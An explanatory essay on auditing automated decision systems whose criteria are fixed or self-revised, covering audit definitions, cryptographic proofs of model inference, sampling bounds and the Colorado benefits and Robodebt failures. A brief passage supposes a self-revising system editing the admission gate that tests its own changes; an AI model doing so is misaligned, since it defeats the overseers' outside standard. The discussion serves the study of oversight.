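# Auditing automated decisions: fixed criteria compared with criteria the system revises itself

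## Fixed and self-revised criteria, and what an audit checks

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who is interviewed or whose tax return is examined more closely, or to prepare such decisions for an official to sign. Each system applies a criterion, which is the rule or learned function that turns the facts of a case into a decision. A lender's criterion can be a single line, such as "refuse any applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is above 40%", where the ratio is the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. It can also be a statistical model with millions of numerical parameters, which nobody could put into words.

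A fixed criterion is set by someone other than the system, and only a person with the authority to do so changes it. A self-revised criterion is one that the system itself changes while in use, by continuing to learn from new cases or by rewriting its own instructions. Anyone checking a decision afterwards needs to know which criterion was in force when the system made it, and how easy that is to find out depends on whether the criterion was fixed or self-revised.

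### What turns an inspection into an audit

Inspection means looking at a system, its criterion or its records. A developer who reads through logs is inspecting, and so is a journalist who sends in test applications. An audit also requires someone independent to compare evidence about the system with a stated standard. Quality managers have long used a similar definition. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the EU Agency for Railways, reproduces it from the international standard ISO 9000:2015, which defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. These audit criteria are called the standard here, to distinguish them from the criterion by which a system decides.

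ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow the standard to come from published standards, statutes, regulations or policies that the organisation wrote for itself. ERA's *Audit evidence* defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that bear on the standard and that someone can verify. A lender's assurance that it used the right limit last March is not evidence unless there is something to check it against.

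The definitions differ on independence. In ERA, one way to demonstrate it is to have no responsibility for the activity under audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require the auditor to be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, but allow both to belong to the same company. They call any auditor with a contract with the audited organisation "internal". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an auditor the organisation hires and "third-party" for one it does not. The same hired firm is therefore internal in one paper and external in the other, so the label on an audit report is of little use unless the reader also knows who chose and paid the auditor.

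*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits that look at how AI systems fit together as a whole, concluded that most of them are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. It found that most had no external, independent auditor. It also counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, so the standard varied from one audit to the next.

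Accountability, a separate matter, is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Birhane and colleagues define accountability as the purpose of an audit. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of it led to the accountability it was meant to achieve. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing for software that interprets DNA evidence, treats an audit as part of a longer process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or has to act on the findings. A badly designed audit can do harm by lending credibility to a poor system, which critics call "audit washing". Even after a careful audit, there can still be nobody with a duty to explain the decision to a refused applicant.

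### Four questions an auditor may be asking

An audit of an automated decision system can address at least four separate questions, each of which needs its own object of examination and its own standard. Asking only whether someone has audited the system is therefore too coarse to be of much use.

| Question | What the auditor examines | The standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion lawful and sensible? | The criterion | Law, policy, and evidence that the criterion serves its purpose |
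| Does the system apply it? | The system's behaviour over many cases | The criterion |
| Did the system apply it in this case? | One decision record | The version in force at that moment |
| Where criteria change, was the change legitimate? | The step from one version to the next | The revision rule |

A version is the exact state of the criterion, model and settings in force at a given moment. A decision record stores the inputs, version and output of one decision. The revision rule determines which changes to a criterion may take effect.

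The criterion appears in different columns of the table because its role depends on the audit question. When an auditor asks whether a 40% limit is lawful, the auditor is examining the limit itself. When the auditor asks whether the software really refuses people above 40%, the limit is the standard for judging the software. Passing the second check doesn't show that the limit is lawful, because a system can apply a discriminatory rule with perfect consistency. If the criterion is a learned function that nobody can put into words, checking whether the system applies it amounts to checking whether the deployed model is the one that somebody approved.

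Existing classifications of audits only partly cover systems that revise their own criteria. *Auditing of AI* (2024) distinguishes between functionality audits that look at the rationale behind decisions, code audits that review the source code, and impact audits that investigate the effects of a system's outputs. A code audit can help show whether a system applies its rule, and an impact audit can give reasons to think the rule is bad, but none of the three directly examines a change from one criterion to another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes retrospective audits of past behaviour from prospective audits, which an auditor can run before release or after a major modification. Auditing after a major modification depends on someone noticing that the modification has happened.

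### From a rule table to a system that edits its own test

Automated decision systems differ in how much of the criterion can change without a person. In rough order:

1. A written rule table. People write the rules, and the software looks up the answer.
2. A frozen model, meaning a trained model whose parameters no longer change. It got its criterion from data, and the criterion then stays put.
3. A model that people retrain on a schedule. Nobody writes the new criterion line by line, but a person chooses the data, starts the training and approves the release, and between releases the criterion is fixed.
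4. A model that keeps learning in use. Its parameters shift as cases come in, possibly after every one.
5. An agent that edits its own instructions. An agent here is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. Part of its criterion sits in a text of instructions or notes, and the agent rewrites that text as it works.
6. A system that can also edit the test by which its edits are judged.

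Scheduled retraining falls near the border between fixed and self-revised criteria. If a person reviews each retrained model and can reject it, the lender has a series of fixed criteria. If a new model goes live every Sunday night without review, the system differs little from one that learns in use, except in how often it changes.

People who run a self-revising system can install an admission gate, a mechanism that tests each proposed change against the revision rule before the change takes effect. For a model that learns in use or an agent that rewrites its instructions, the gate gives an auditor a standard outside the system for checking each change. If the system can edit the gate or the rule behind it, the auditor loses that outside standard, and passing the test is weak evidence because the system may have rewritten the test.

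"Fixed" and "readable" are different properties. A rule table is both. A frozen neural network is fixed, but hardly anyone can read the criterion it encodes. An agent's instructions may change hourly and still be in plain English, though the language model may not follow them faithfully. "Learned" and "self-revised" also mean different things. The frozen network learned its criterion but no longer revises it, while the agent revises its criterion even if the underlying model's parameters never change.

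Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, make a similar distinction from the auditor's side. They define auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently evaluated against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They grant that transparency and explanation make an audit easier, which seems right. A readable criterion saves the auditor a lot of work, but the auditor still needs logs to see what happened to a particular applicant.

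### Why methods built for static systems fail for changing ones

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how changes in AI systems affect an auditor's work. It draws on interviews with 26 experts (fourteen technical specialists, four assessors and eight researchers). The interviews covered assessment, a broader category than audit that also includes testing, monitoring and certification. According to the paper, AI systems change in three ways: by accident, as when the incoming data shift; through updates such as retraining; and by design, when the system learns as it runs.

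All three weaken the premise of conventional assessment that a system can be examined once, certified for a set period, and reassessed only if it changes substantially. Certification under the EU's data protection regulation follows this pattern. It is valid for three years, with yearly surveillance, so long as nothing substantial changes.

Assessors first have difficulty knowing when to reassess a system that learns in use. When developers update ordinary software, they know what the change is meant to do, and they build and test it before release. A self-learning system gathers its own training data and adjusts its logic in response to triggers in the incoming cases, typically with no human steering. The assessor does not know the triggers and so cannot plan around them. The assessor also cannot easily tell a desired change from an undesired one, because the learning process is opaque and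 there may be too little time between learning cycles to study the outputs. One interviewee gave the example of an image recognition system that keeps learning to identify a company's new employees. If most of them are white, the system may get better at recognising white people than people of colour, long after it passed its first bias check. The interviewees said that very often the whole system needs reassessment after each round of learning, not only the part that changed. Brecker and colleagues list that burden among the main reasons why organisations avoid continuous learning when they lack the time and budget.

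An assessment can also become outdated when the system itself does not change. The grocery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had changed customers' shopping habits. The property company Zillow lost $304 million on houses it had overpaid for after its pricing algorithm failed to keep up with the market. Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour, or in the cases it handles, after someone last checked it, and it is usually less abrupt or expensive than in these examples. Interviewees pointed out that static systems often get permission to enter markets where self-learning ones do not, although static systems can also fall out of compliance.

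Brecker and colleagues conclude that assessors should replace fixed validity periods with one set for each system, according to how fast its inputs and surroundings change. They also advise against switching the learning off so that the old methods fit again, because a system that cannot learn gets worse as conditions change. In their view, how much reassessment is worth paying for depends on the stakes. They say an organisation may reasonably skip it for a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour, but that skipping it to save money is unacceptable for credit loans and hiring decisions.

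This evidence has limits. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, mostly with people working in Europe, before agents that rewrite their own instructions were in common use. The interviewees also said that most AI systems at the time could not learn continuously, so some of what they said about self-learning systems was based on expectation rather than experience. The claim that unchanged systems lose validity has firmer support, because it happened at Instacart and Zillow.

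Later work on general-purpose AI models reaches a similar conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and as people use it differently. They want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. A lender would then know when to stop relying on last year's audit, but an applicant would still not know which limit the system had applied to her. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that when a system reconfigures itself, the settings behind its outputs change over time, and nobody can tell which setting produced a given output without logs of those changes.

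### A lender, three limits and one applicant

An invented case shows how the four audit questions differ. A lender refuses loans to anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 40%. People at the lender set this limit, which is version 1 of the criterion. The system may adjust the limit based on repayment data. It lowers the limit to 36% in version 7 and raises it to 41% in version 12. No person writes either change.

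Version 7 of the system refuses an applicant with a ratio of 38%, though version 1 would have accepted her. By the time she complains, version 12 is running, and it accepts her if a clerk enters her details again.

This criterion is one number that anyone can read in every version, so any difficulty in auditing her case comes only from the changes to it.

An auditor would have to check four things. The first is whether the 36% limit was lawful and sensible, which includes finding out whether borrowers between 36% and 40% really were failing to repay more often or whether the system had reacted to a bad month. The second is whether, while version 7 was in force, the system refused people above 36% and did not refuse people below it on this ground. The third is whether the system applied the limit correctly in her case, which depends on whether version 7 was running when it made her decision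 and whether 38% was her true ratio rather than the result of a mistyped salary. The fourth is whether the change was legitimate. The lender allowed the system to adjust the limit, but perhaps not by four percentage points, and perhaps not without telling anyone. The later rise to 41% makes this harder to judge, since it could mean that the cut was a mistake or only that conditions had improved. The outcome of her appeal depends largely on which records the lender kept.

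### Four positions

People take four positions on cases like hers. Some would have the lender fix the criterion and let only an authorised person change it. They argue that an audit resembles a hypothesis test and so needs a hypothesis that doesn't change. Sceptics reply that fixing the criterion is not enough, because a fixed model can be unreadable and even a plain rule can rest on bad inputs or go unrecorded. A third group would let the criterion change and audit whom the system accepts and refuses, and what happens to those people afterwards. A fourth would let the system revise its criterion within limits that people set and assess in advance, with an admission gate to stop any change that falls outside them.

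They disagree first about whether anyone can reliably reconstruct version 7 once the system has moved on to version 12 and, if not, whether an audit of overall results can make up for it. They also disagree about the law, where much depends on whether moving the limit from 40% to 36% is a modification that needs fresh approval or part of the ordinary running of a system already approved. Finally, they disagree about who owes the applicant an explanation for a 36% limit that no person chose.

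## The case for criteria fixed by someone other than the system

People who favour fixed criteria start from the fact that an auditor can find a decision wrong only by comparing it with something the decider could not adjust afterwards. If the lender could choose its limit after seeing each application, it could refuse the woman with a ratio of 38% and record a limit of 36%, then accept the next applicant at 39% and record a limit of 40%. Every decision would match its recorded limit, but an auditor would learn nothing from this because no decision could have failed the check.

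### The argument from the rule of law

Legal philosophers made a version of this argument long before lenders automated their decisions. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways, listed in the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008). Rex can decide every case ad hoc, keep his rules from the people they affect, or apply them retroactively. His rules can be incomprehensible, contradictory or impossible to obey. He can also change them so often that nobody can plan by them, and his officials can administer rules that differ from the ones he announced. Fuller called the qualities missing in the last two cases constancy and congruence.

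Constancy is a matter of degree. A legislature may amend a tax law every year, but people cannot organise their lives around a law that changes from day to day. Similarly, a loan applicant with a ratio of 42% who knows about the lender's 40% limit can pay off a credit card, get down to 38% and apply. If the system has lowered the limit to 36% in the meantime, she is still over it. If the lender still advertises 40%, its practice also lacks congruence, and an auditor can establish that only because there is an announced rule to compare with the practice.

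The analogy with law is imperfect. People cannot opt out of the law, whereas a refused borrower can try another lender, and a private business may have good reasons to keep its formula secret. The argument therefore applies most directly to public agencies that grant visas or benefits. Even public agencies cannot always be expected to publish their rules, since a tax authority that published its signs of fraud would help people evade tax. Constancy and congruence are easier to require, because an auditor can check both without publishing the rule.

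### Separating the rule-maker from the rule-applier

A rule can be public and constant and still be unfair if whoever applies it also wrote it with particular people in mind. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, trace this objection to the American principle of due process. In 1894 the US Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because general laws, not laws made to affect her individually, had determined her rights. Kroll, Huey and colleagues also imagine a corrupt tax authority that chooses whom it wants to audit, guesses what their tax returns will contain, and writes a rule that catches them, so that every audit follows the rule. The remedy is to settle the rule before the decider knows whom it will affect.

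When a credit committee sets a limit and software applies it, setting the rule is separate from deciding cases. A self-revising system does both, changing the limit based on what happened in earlier cases. This can cause problems even when nobody has a corrupt motive. For example, if three borrowers in a small town default in the same month, the system might tighten its limit for the next applicant there because of her neighbours' bad luck, without anyone considering whether that is reasonable.

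The argument supports fixing the criterion in advance more strongly than it supports having someone other than the system fix it. If a system revised its own limit at midnight and then kept it for a day, an auditor could still check that day's decisions against a rule set beforehand. Having someone else set the limit adds a review before the system refuses anyone under it. It also usually means fewer changes, so applicants in March and April face the same rule.

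### Procedural regularity and how to prove it

Kroll and colleagues turned these legal ideas into a property that software can demonstrate. They call it procedural regularity: the decider applies an announced set of rules consistently in each case. In their account, computer science can assure four things:

- The decider used the same policy or rule for every decision.
- The decider fully specified the policy, and reliably recorded it, before knowing who the particular subjects would be.
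- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

They argue that publishing the source code often fails to show all this. The code may have to stay secret, and the inputs may be private. A reader who has the code still cannot tell from it whether it produced a given decision. If a system updates itself after every case, any disclosure is out of date as soon as the operator makes it.

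They propose two cryptographic tools instead. A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. It is a short string computed from a file, and it reveals nothing about the file. The operator can later open it with a key, and cannot open it to show any other file. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Together they work as follows:

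1. The operator computes a commitment to the criterion and publishes it somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.
2. The system decides a case. The operator computes two more commitments, one to the applicant's data and one to the outcome.
3. The operator issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed criterion, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome.
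4. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof and checks that the commitment to the criterion is the same one that the operator used for everybody.
5. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the operator to open the commitments and can confirm that the contents match.

Suppose the lender has committed to version 1, with its 40% limit, and someone quietly lowers the limit to 36%. The system then refuses the applicant with a ratio of 38%. The lender cannot produce a valid proof, because the committed criterion would accept her. She finds out that something is wrong without learning the limit or seeing anyone else's salary.

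Commitments alone would protect the applicant less well than commitments combined with a proof for each decision. A lender could publish a meaningless string or claim to have lost the key, and she would find out only when a court asked for the contents. The court could then assume that the missing file would have hurt the lender's case, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence. Requiring a proof with each decision would expose the problem immediately.

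The paper's main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The lottery for fiscal year 2012 at first produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the US government favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. Making the process public would not resolve these doubts, because the software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Applicants also do not want their names published. Kroll and colleagues would have the State Department commit to its source code well in advance, commit to all the application data, and then prove that together they produce the announced winners. The random numbers would come from a seed, a short random value from which the program computes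 all the others, so that an auditor can replay the draw. A public ceremony or the applicants themselves could help supply the seed, which would stop officials from rerunning the lottery until they liked the result.

Commitments also help verify that the approved version is the one in use. Many American jurisdictions must certify voting software before an election, yet officials have often run newer, uncertified versions to get a bug fix or an extra feature. If the certifying body held a commitment to the version it had tested, it could detect the substitution.

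### What the proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A lender can commit to an unlawful limit, or to one that a programmer encoded wrongly, and then prove that it applied that limit to everyone. The next section deals with such cases. The proof also does not establish that the committed data are accurate. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's salary, the proof will correctly show that the criterion refuses a person with the mistyped salary.

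Completeness is another gap. A lottery operator could add entries that belong to no real applicant and give any visa they win to a friend. The paper describes preventing this as technically difficult and cites research on secure voting for methods. A lender could similarly decide some applications outside the system and create no commitments for them.

The proof can cover some questions of substance. For instance, the lender could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different. Someone must first decide whether this is the right test of fairness, which is a policy question.

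Kroll and colleagues were more cautious about machine learning, because a designer who trains a model never writes the decision rule and so cannot check it directly. But a frozen model is a file of numbers, and an operator can commit to it like any other file. The amount of computation the proofs required held the idea back.

### Proofs for machine-learning models in 2025 and 2026

Proving that 38 is below 40 takes very little computing, but a proof for a neural network has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that producing such proofs is the bottleneck, while checking them takes little computing. Most of the recent work is on language models, where the usual worry is that a provider will silently substitute a cheaper model for the advertised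 one. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, points out that only contracts currently deter this. Auditors already face the same problem when an operator runs something other than the approved version.

*Jolt Atlas* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) report how long proofs take for small models on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time for zkLLM, an earlier proof system that researchers often use as a baseline. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and describes FlashProve, a competing system from the AI company Anthropic.

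| Model and number of parameters | What the proof covers | Proving speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 0.25 million | One run of the model | 14 seconds on a laptop | *Jolt Atlas* |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | One run, with zkLLM | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
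| A 13-billion-parameter model | 2,048 tokens, with zkLLM | 803 seconds on one graphics processor | Xia and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens, with Sable | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion (16.15 billion active per token) | Windows of 1,024 tokens, with FlashProve | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

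A token is a word or part of a word. The tests used different machines, input lengths and security settings, so the rows show what is feasible but are not a fair basis for ranking the systems.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public prices. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that roughly 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for openly published models and for auditors. The proofs also apply to a version of the model rebuilt in whole-number arithmetic, whose most likely next token matches the original model's in 86.3% of positions. An agency that wanted such proofs would have to approve and deploy the rebuilt version, because they do not cover the original. FlashProve hides the parameters, but according to Solberg, each of its proofs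 checks only one token by default.

Claims about other very large models need care. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but this claim doesn't give a proving time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proved a sample of the layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but reports only one run at that size.

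Operators who find proofs too slow have alternatives with weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol whose checks take about 12 milliseconds, but the protocol relies on assumptions about how well one can tell computations apart instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions. Xia and colleagues also list trusted hardware, which is fast but requires trusting the manufacturer, and fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which give only statistical evidence.

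A few minutes is too long to wait for a proof in a live conversation, but the delay matters much less for a visa or mortgage decision. Wang intends NanoZK for high-stakes decisions and audits, not chat. Credit models are also usually far smaller than language models. The computation required is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for individual decisions, although most of these proof systems are research prototypes.

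The same research lends some unexpected support to fixed criteria. An operator with a frozen model commits to its parameters once and reuses the commitment. If the model keeps learning, every update needs a new commitment, and showing that the update followed the declared procedure requires a proof as well. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves single steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a less demanding method, which proves only that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs the auditor chooses. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, regardless of how long they had been trained, but it does not show how they were trained.

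### An ordinary audit of a fixed system

If the criterion is fixed, an auditor can check a lot without any of this cryptography. In the lender's case, the auditor would first take a copy of the criterion, the software and the settings, and confirm that they were in force for the whole period. The auditor, not the lender, would then draw a random sample from the complete list of decisions, recompute each sampled decision from the stored inputs, and compare the result with what the applicant was told. A mismatch might come from a bug in the handling of joint applications, or from a clerk who overrode the system.

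The list has to be complete, or the lender can hide bad decisions by leaving them off. Hash-chained logs, which a later section describes, make that harder. Solberg notes that the same neural network's output can vary with the software routines, the number of requests handled together and the order of additions. An auditor must hold those settings constant too, or agree in advance how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

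If the sample is clean, a short calculation shows how much the auditor has learned. Let p be the true share of decisions that would not match. The chance that one random case matches is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent cases all match is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than one such sample in twenty would come out clean. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. A single mismatch among 300 cases raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

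Under a 1% bound, a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year could still pass with almost 1,000 mismatches. The bound is much looser for small groups. If 2% of applicants are recent immigrants, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and if all six are clean, the auditor can only conclude that the group's mismatch rate is below 39%. Where the records are good, it may be better for the auditor to recompute every decision by machine and use the sample for checks that need a person, such as comparing recorded salaries with payslips.

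The result is also evidence about decisions the system has not made yet. A fixed system treats the same case the same way in June as it did in March. Its overall mismatch rate is an average across kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is, so the rate stays the same and the March audit still holds as long as the version and the mix of cases do not change.

A change in the mix of applications can make an audit result out of date even if the system stays the same. Suppose the software gets half of all self-employed applicants wrong and no others, and they make up 1% of applications. The mismatch rate is then 0.5%, and an auditor has about a 22% chance of finding no mismatches in a random sample of 300 cases. If the self-employed later make up 20% of applications, the mismatch rate rises to 10%. An auditor should therefore record the mix of cases along with the system's version.

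When the version changes, the old sample describes a system that is no longer running. Most of the earlier evidence is still useful if a person edited one number in a rule table and the auditor can confirm that the software around it is the same. But if a model was retrained, any of its answers may have changed, so the auditor cannot assume that the earlier evidence still applies.

The lender with twelve versions in a year is harder to audit. Suppose an auditor samples 300 decisions spread evenly over the versions, recomputes each one with the version that made it and finds no mismatch. The 1% bound then holds for the year's decisions taken together. But each version has only 25 of those cases, so its own bound is about 11%, and version 13 has not been tested. Auditing 300 cases for every version would mean checking 3,600 in total, and with twelve separate bounds at 95% confidence, the chance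 that at least one is wrong could be 46%. Sequential tests, which the section on auditing results explains, are designed for such repeated checks.

### Audits as hypothesis tests

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur generalize this kind of reasoning in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treat the system as a function that turns cases into outputs, and the standard as a condition the function either meets or does not. The auditor starts from a presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Before collecting evidence, auditors have to decide how often they can tolerate rejecting the presumption wrongly and state their assumptions, including which distribution the cases come from.

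The auditor's starting presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, weak evidence is not enough to fail it, so the company gains by handing over as little data as possible. A lender that supplied ten records would pass as easily as one that supplied 300. If the auditor presumes that the system does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. In the case of the 300 clean records, the auditor presumes a mismatch rate of 1% or more, and the sample is strong enough to reject that.

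Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name the null hypothesis. This is a defect because a statistically significant result can only count against a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is unbiased, and it is, no amount of data will produce a significant result confirming it.

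The framework gives only limited support for fixed criteria. The test needs a hypothesis that stays the same and evidence that comes entirely from the system in question. If the hypothesis is "this software applies the 40% limit", changing the limit changes the hypothesis. But a hypothesis such as "this tool selects men and women at similar rates" can stay the same across many versions of the tool, although each version needs fresh evidence.

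Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its parameters, and the trained model itself. The first three are useful for spotting careless practice, but the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need, at a minimum, black-box access to the trained model, meaning they can submit any case they like and see the output. This keeps trade secrets safe and lets auditors test cases that have not come up yet. They can also reuse the same procedure after the developer rebuilds the model. Black-box access does not reveal what the developers intended, and it may not show whether the system made a mistake in a particular case.

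Kroll and colleagues rate black-box testing lower, calling it the least powerful of the available methods. The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other proposes that designers build in something better. Both also recognise that a system can behave differently under test. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. An auditor can guard against this by holding a commitment to the tested version and receiving proofs that later decisions came from it.

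Black-box access helps the refused applicant only if an auditor can query the version of the system that refused her. If the lender had kept its limit fixed, the auditor could enter her details today and get the answer the system should have given her then.

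## The objection that a fixed criterion does not make a decision auditable

Sceptics accept that an auditor can check a fixed criterion more easily than one that changes, but doubt that the check is worth much. A system can satisfy procedural regularity while applying a rule that is unlawful, badly suited to the case, or impossible for anyone to read. Most of the evidence comes from public agencies, because courts, inquiries and ombudsmen investigate the agencies' mistakes and publish what they find.

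### Colorado's nine hundred incorrect rules

Before a computer applies a public rule, a legislature usually passes a statute, an agency writes a policy to carry it out, and programmers translate the policy into code. Any of them can make a mistake, and the computer will then apply that mistake to everyone.

The Colorado Benefits Management System went live in September 2004. It worked out who could have food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor's software applied the tables to each family's details. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), found that by April 2007 programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system. She took the figure from the release notes in which the state listed its corrections, so it leaves out any wrong rule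 that nobody had yet noticed. Her examples include these:

| What the software did | Why it was wrong | Corrected in |
|---|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women "not in an approved facility" | Federal law did not allow the refusal | February 2005 |
| Ignored phone bills when adding up a household's expenses for food stamps | Federal rules count them as an expense | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too little | Federal law requires 20 hours of work a week | July 2005 |
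| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Colorado law disqualifies people with a drug conviction only if the court found that they had misused food stamps | February 2007 |
| Refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of their income or assets | Neither federal nor state law authorised the limits | March 2007 |

*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article on the same problem, attributes erroneous rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention. Programmers knew little about benefits policy, and Citron adds that programmers tend to prefer yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. For instance, the federal food stamp rules limit unemployed adults without children to three months of help, but the limit has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code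 the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Corrections were slow. A newspaper reported the problem with the cancer patients in May 2005, almost two years before programmers fixed it. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to make the software produce the right answers, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the federal government in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps.

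The workarounds are a particular problem for auditors who recompute a fixed system's decisions. If a caseworker entered a false income to get past a wrong rule, the auditor's recalculation would match the recorded outcome, even though both the rule and the income were wrong. The system also kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so a family that lost its benefits could not easily tell whether the cause was a badly coded rule or a mistake about its circumstances.

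People who favour fixed criteria can reply that Colorado's errors were easy to state and correct. Each was an entry in a table that a lawyer could compare with the statute. Because people made the changes and dated them, an outsider could count the errors years later and see when each correction took effect. But nobody made that comparison before the launch. The contractor did not test whether the tables matched the policy, and the state tried the system for only twenty days in a few counties before using it everywhere.

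Citron's remedies mostly strengthen the checks on fixed rules. She wants vendors to publish their source code. Independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, and agencies would run these through the software before launch, during the rollout and whenever the policy changed. Every system would record which facts and rules produced each decision. If Colorado had done this, an auditor could have told whether an error came from a wrong rule or a wrong income figure, provided caseworkers had no reason to enter fictitious data.

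### Robodebt and the consistent use of an unlawful formula

In Colorado, programmers distorted policies that were mostly lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a worse problem, because its central formula was unlawful and the software applied it as intended. The scheme began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It used income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

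An invented example shows why this goes wrong. A woman works from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights. In January she stops working, starts a degree and receives a student benefit until the tax year ends in June. She truthfully reports no earnings while she studies. The tax office has a yearly total of $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system treats her as having hidden $1,000 a fortnight while she was studying, and it calculates a debt.

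The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and tax year do not coincide. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

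The sampling audit described in the previous section would not have caught this. An auditor could have recomputed 300 of these debts with the averaging formula, found 300 matches and reported a mismatch rate below about 1%, even if all 300 debts were unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. Some officials had reason to suspect this from the start. The LSJ, an Australian lawyers' magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for a change in the law throughout January and February 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet nevertheless did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading.

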